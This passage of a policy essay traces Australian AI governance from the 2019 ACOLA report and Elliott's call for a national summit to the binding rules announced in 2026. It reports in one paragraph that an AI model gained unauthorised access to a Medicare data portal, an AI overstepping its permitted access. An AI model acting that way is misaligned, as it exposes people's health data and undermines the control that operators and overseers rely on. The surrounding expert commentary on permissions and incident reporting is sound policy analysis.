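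Zenner's point is a strong argument against copying the Act wholesale. A country that did so would also copy the provisions that overlap with other European laws, and these may not match Australian law. But his advice doesn't contradict Elliott's claim. Elliott asked for "regulation" without saying whether it should be new, and hearing a visiting European explain what went wrong is a good example of learning from Europe. Using existing law also takes work, because somebody has to check the privacy, consumer, discrimination and safety statutes for gaps.

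In *Australia has a chance to avoid Europe's innovation trap*, the American law professor Christopher Yoo worries about cost. He thinks Australia can govern AI without suppressing its benefits, provided it avoids the expensive mistakes of others. He still wants innovation to come with "appropriate safeguards". Elliott's stated aim in 2019 was also a balance between innovation and risk, though the two may disagree about where that balance lies.

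Other critics think the Act does too little. Roger Clarke, an Australian consultant on technology and privacy, considers it unlikely to bring order to "the current chaos of AI applications" and hopes that evaluations like his will help produce a better scheme. The Australian Institute of International Affairs essay *The EU AI Act and the Normative Challenge to Regulate Emerging Technologies* welcomes the Act as a step in the right direction but considers it too flawed to be the last word. These objections, too, are reasons to study the Act closely rather than treat it as a finished model.

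### Whether EU rules still spread

Australia may not be entirely free to choose whether to follow EU rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the way these rules spread to other countries because of the size of the European market. A company that must meet a European rule may find it simpler to meet it everywhere, and governments may then write similar rules of their own. Both happened with the GDPR.

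In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2025 essay for the European Liberal Forum, Stanford researcher and former Hong Kong legislator Charles Mok argues that the effect is weaker for AI. The United States and China now compete through subsidies and export controls, which the EU finds harder to match because its members have no single industrial policy. Many countries want models trained in their own languages and under their own control. Support is also weaker within the EU, where some in industry and government, especially in France and Germany, say the AI Act is too burdensome for small firms. Mok still thinks the European market has much the same pull as before, but he wants the EU to rely less on regulation alone and do more to shape global standards.

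His reasons are plausible, but neither he nor those who expect the Act to spread have counted how many countries have copied it or how many companies apply it worldwide. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, says only that the Act could become a template, in *The European Union A.I. Act 2024* (2025). In *EU regulates AI*, the lawyers Crowe and Kapilan (2024) expected it to influence Australian rules. They stated more firmly that the Act applies directly to Australian organisations in certain cases. For example, an Adelaide company that sells recruitment software in Germany will have to comply whatever the Australian government decides.

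If Mok is right, Australia has less need to match European law for the sake of trade. That weakens one argument for copying European law, but Elliott never made that argument. His claim that other governments acted earlier does not depend on whether countries continue to copy European law.

A different objection does apply to Elliott, who assumed that moving early is an advantage when he called Australia's lateness unfortunate. Federation University's *Is a light touch regulation of AI in Australia feasible?* points out that a country that delays its own rules can watch how EU and US rules work, as if in "an international test environment on public display". Zenner's regrets and the proposed delay to the high-risk duties suggest that going first had drawbacks for the EU. This is a better argument for delaying a law than for delaying a review, and Elliott's comment in the press release was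 about a late review. According to the same article, Australian businesses may not be able to wait. Watching also helps only if someone records what works, and Elliott's network had planned work of that kind in 2018.

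## The call for a national summit, and what Australia did

Elliott helped write the ACOLA report, the review he thought Australia had been late to undertake. On 30 July 2019, the day the report was launched, he called for a national summit on AI. The summit was his own idea and not one of ACOLA's recommendations, although the University of South Australia's press release presented them together.

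### The ACOLA report

ACOLA brings together Australia's academies of science, engineering, the humanities and the social sciences. The National Science and Technology Council and the Chief Scientist commissioned the report to guide decisions over the next ten years. Elliott was one of its seven authors, along with the computer scientist Toby Walsh and the anthropologist Genevieve Bell. He wrote that he had spent nine months on the working group.

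ACOLA's *The effective and ethical development of artificial intelligence* presents AI as a major opportunity that carries global risks, and names technological unemployment and lethal autonomous weapons. Elliott's warning about the same pair is therefore ACOLA's as much as his own. The report calls for a national framework and suggests five actions:

- education that helps the public understand AI
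- advice on buying AI, especially for government agencies and smaller firms
- better regulation of AI and of "cyber-physical systems" (machines such as driverless cars, in which software controls moving parts), through existing institutions
- design requirements that draw on several disciplines and have good social effects
- investment in AI science, in its application and in skills

The press release lists the same five but leaves out the words about existing institutions. ACOLA thought that human rights frameworks and the rules on privacy and data security gave "ample scope" to govern much of AI, and that governments should modify them only where necessary. Because Elliott calls for more intervention in the release, a reader could easily think that ACOLA wanted new regulators and new laws. Five years later, Kai Zenner gave Australians much the same advice as ACOLA had.

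ACOLA did propose one new institution, an independently led AI body that would bring together government, universities and business. It would provide leadership on the framework, promote codes of practice and perhaps oversee how people design and use AI. ACOLA compared it to the Australian Communications and Media Authority, but the Authority enforces laws, whereas a body that promotes codes may have no power to compel anyone. ACOLA also left open whether the government should create the body or give the job to an existing one, and what would make it independent.

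ACOLA called early public engagement and consultation essential, and it wanted the people whom AI affects to take part in regulating it. But the reason it gave in its key findings was that public trust will be "critical to enable acceptance and uptake of the technology". On that reasoning, engagement succeeds if people end up using AI, which leaves little room for a public that studies the evidence and wants less AI.

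### What Elliott proposed

Elliott wrote that he thought Australia urgently needed a summit of politicians, policymakers, business and industry leaders and "people from the broader community" to consider how to create a common framework for the ethical development of AI, in Australia and internationally. He called ACOLA's report only the start of public engagement. His article carries a note separating his views from ACOLA's. ACOLA thought political leaders were well placed to guide a national discussion, but did not include a summit in its key findings or its five actions.

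Elliott gave almost no further detail. The University of South Australia release refers to the people from the broader community as "community representatives". The first phrase could include a shop worker who answered an advertisement, while the second suggests somebody who speaks for an organisation. Elliott didn't explain how either group would be chosen, whether the participants would vote, or whether a minister would have to adopt their conclusions or even reply to them. He also didn't mention that the government was already developing an ethical framework. It had put draft principles out for comment that April and published the final, voluntary version in November.

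The missing details determine what kind of event this would be. In a consultation, the government publishes a paper and anyone may reply, but respondents need not meet and the government makes the decision. A summit brings people together in one room, usually by invitation and for a day or two. Its strength is that powerful people can make commitments to each other in public. A citizens' assembly chooses its members by lottery so that they resemble the population. They hear from experts, debate over several days or weekends, and vote on recommendations. South Australia held one in 2016, called a citizens' jury, on whether to store other countries' nuclear waste, and two thirds of its more than 300 members said no.

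In the earlier example of the supermarket robots, a night worker could send a submission to a consultation if she heard about it. Her union secretary might get an invitation to a summit. The worker herself might be picked for an assembly and have several weekends to study the question.

Three of the four groups on Elliott's list already have ways to reach a minister. He may have intended this, since a framework that business and government have not agreed to is unlikely to have much effect. But people whose troubles are still private have no representative to send to a summit, so the list fits awkwardly with his later worry, in "Democracy After AI", that private troubles no longer become public issues.

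### How governments have involved the public

Aaronson and Zable (2023), in *Missing Persons*, studied whether governments had involved their citizens in writing national AI strategies. They began with 68 countries and the EU, of which 43 had a strategy by October 2022. For those that had engaged the public, they used official documents and websites, and contacted some of the agencies, to answer five questions: how and when the government engaged people, what information it gave them, whether it tried to reach a wide range of them, who took part, and whether it used what they said. They then adapted a scale from the International Association for Public Participation, which runs from informing people to consulting them, involving them, collaborating with them and letting them decide.

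Only 18 governments had tried to engage the public, and 13 had issued an open invitation to comment. Four (Chile, Germany, the United States and Uruguay) offered evidence that comments had shaped the final text. No government reached the level of collaboration, which required working with the public from the start and showing that its concerns had influenced decisions. The figure of four is generous, because Germany consulted only organisations and did not explicitly say how it had used their comments. Aaronson and Zable inferred an effect from the space its strategy gave to summarising them.

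Chile came closest. It started with a small group of experts, published an outline, and then held webinars, regional meetings, a formal consultation and workshops that people organised themselves. As a result, the government added new objectives, as well as plans to promote the regulation of personal data. Australia was among the 13 with an open invitation. It published a discussion paper in 2020 and received 90 submissions, but gave no information about who sent them.

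The study may have missed governments that changed their minds after reading a comment but didn't say so. Aaronson and Zable argue that participation builds trust in AI, but they did not test this or judge whether any of the consultations worked well. Their sample is not representative of the world, and they left out Colombia because it had spread its strategy over several documents.

The findings still support Elliott's complaint that public engagement had barely begun, but they give less support to the summit he described. Governments usually started with experts, and the wider public came in late or not at all. A summit of leaders would repeat that pattern unless someone also recruited members of the public and explained the subject to them beforehand. Chile's experience suggests that the meetings before and after a summit would matter more than the summit itself, and that the government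 should publish what it changed.

### Voluntary rules, 2019 to 2025

Australia's biggest public consultation on AI ran from 1 June to 4 August 2023. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared it with similar exercises in the United States and Colombia. The government received 510 submissions, and total attendance at its roundtables and a virtual town hall was 549. Individuals wrote 36 per cent of the submissions it published, and firms about 24 per cent. The background papers assumed that readers already knew something about AI governance. During the same months, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno think this may have made people keener to take part.

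The government published an interim response on 17 January 2024. It linked some comments to actions, including a temporary expert group to help design rules, which worked until 30 September that year. Aaronson and Moreno decline to call any of the three governments "responsive", because none really changed its policies after reading the comments. This seems a little harsh on Australia. By their own account, it explained how submissions had led to the expert group, while the other two governments documented nothing similar. But a temporary expert group is a modest result for 510 submissions, and it is not public deliberation.

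In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. They would have applied to high-risk uses across the economy, much like the corresponding part of the EU AI Act, but they never became law. According to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended against them in August 2025. It preferred to rely on existing laws that apply to any technology, and feared that new laws would discourage innovation. ACOLA had also leaned towards existing law, so the Commission was closer to ACOLA on this point than Elliott was.

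That same month Australia held the nearest thing to a summit, when the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, gathered leaders from across the economy for a roundtable. The meeting was about productivity, but AI did come up. Middleton (2026) reports in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* that the head of the prime minister's department told the guests that a ban on public servants using their personal AI accounts for work had proved unenforceable.

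The National AI Plan followed in December 2025. In its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, the Australian Government committed to preparing for AI-related incidents under the national crisis framework. The government also set up an AI Safety Institute, whose role is closer to an adviser's than a regulator's. According to the government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, the institute is to evaluate new AI capabilities, share information and support timely action on risks.

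The Senate committee on adopting AI finished its final report in November 2024, but the Australian Government (2026) did not table its response until 1 April 2026, about sixteen months later. The government could easily take longer to answer a summit that had no agreed procedure for a reply.

### The turn to binding rules in 2026

In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese (2026) announced mandatory "Australian Standards for AI". He also created an Office of AI in his department to coordinate the work, and aimed to bring a bill to Parliament early in 2027. The Australian Government's accompanying release, also titled *AI in Australia's interests*, shows that the standards then mainly covered data centres. Operators of large ones would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the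 grid and use water efficiently. The government also promised that artists and journalists would keep control over the use of their work to train AI.

Albanese told his audience that people without technical expertise should have a say in AI too, but gave few details of how. The government would consult industry and trading partners closely and seek agreement from state and territory leaders. For everyone else there would be "genuine community engagement", and local communities would have some input on where data centres go.

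He also said that Australia would be the first country to bring these issues into a single national framework. In *Australia wants to 'manage' AI. What will that look like?*, Matulionyte (2026) calls this overstated, since the EU had adopted its AI Act in 2024 and set up its own AI Office. The claim is easier to defend for data centres than for AI as a whole.

The following week, ministers published a wider list of safety priorities. According to Henry Fraser, of the law school at Queensland University of Technology, they include a digital duty of care, further privacy reform, safety at work and a framework for automated decisions by government. In August the government agreed to a joint select committee on AI, whose hearings give people another way to put their views to Parliament.

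In September, OpenAI told the government that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to a Medicare data portal in June. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the company sent its message to a generic inbox that staff check once a day. The government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations.

On 10 November Albanese announced a new regulator and binding duties for companies that develop frontier models, the most advanced kind. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and use, and quickly notify the government of incidents. Those that failed to comply could face significant penalties. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator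 and mandatory incident reporting* places these duties within the Australian Standards legislation, so they too depend on the bill.

The new duties in the November plan apply to companies that build frontier models, whereas the guardrails of 2024 would have covered an employer's recruitment software. The plan resembles the EU's rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. It also fits Elliott's argument that nobody can predict the effects of AI, because incident reports let a regulator learn about harms that nobody foresaw.

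However, reports come after the damage is done. In The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026), the software engineering researcher Chetan Arora welcomes the plan as a first step but thinks the Medicare breach was a failure of permissions as well as reporting. He wants companies to document what each AI agent may do unsupervised and make the agent stop when a system denies it access. His colleague Geoff Webb wants the law to make clear that those who create and deploy AI systems are responsible for what the systems do.

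### What Elliott and ACOLA got

The table compares their requests with Australian policy up to early December 2026.

| Request | Who made it | What Australia did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National summit on AI | Elliott | Roundtables and a virtual town hall in 2023; productivity roundtable in 2025 | Not met |
| Common ethical framework | Elliott | Voluntary ethics principles in 2019 | Partly met |
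| Independently led AI body | ACOLA | Temporary expert group, AI Safety Institute, Office of AI; regulator announced | Partly met |
| Binding rules | Elliott ("regulation"); ACOLA, where existing law falls short | Guardrails not enacted; new duties announced but no bill yet | Partly met |
| Public education | Both | A free introductory course; talks between education ministers | Partly met |

The judgement that Australia has partly met ACOLA's call for an independent body depends mostly on the planned regulator. The Office of AI is not independent because it sits in the prime minister's department, though being there may help it coordinate ministers. The regulator would have stronger powers than ACOLA clearly asked for. Whether it will be independently led depends on who can appoint and dismiss its head, which the November announcement did not settle.

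Progress on public education is the hardest to judge. TAFE NSW, a public vocational college, has offered a free short introduction to AI with the National AI Centre, similar to the small qualifications Elliott suggested. In July Albanese said education ministers were discussing the effects of AI in schools. Neither amounts to the national effort to improve public understanding of AI that ACOLA put first on its list.

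The lack of a summit, or anything equivalent, still has consequences. Before the Victorian state election of November 2026, voters could object to particular data centres, but their concerns about the AI industry as a whole "have nowhere to go", according to the Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media*.

There is no evidence that Elliott brought about any of the measures in the table, and the latest ones appear to have had other causes. Lexie White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, describes the November plan as the government's response to the Medicare breach. In July, before anyone in the government knew of the breach, Albanese cited Australia's ban on social media for under-16s as his main precedent. He asked his audience to imagine how different things would be if the world had acted on social media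 a decade earlier.
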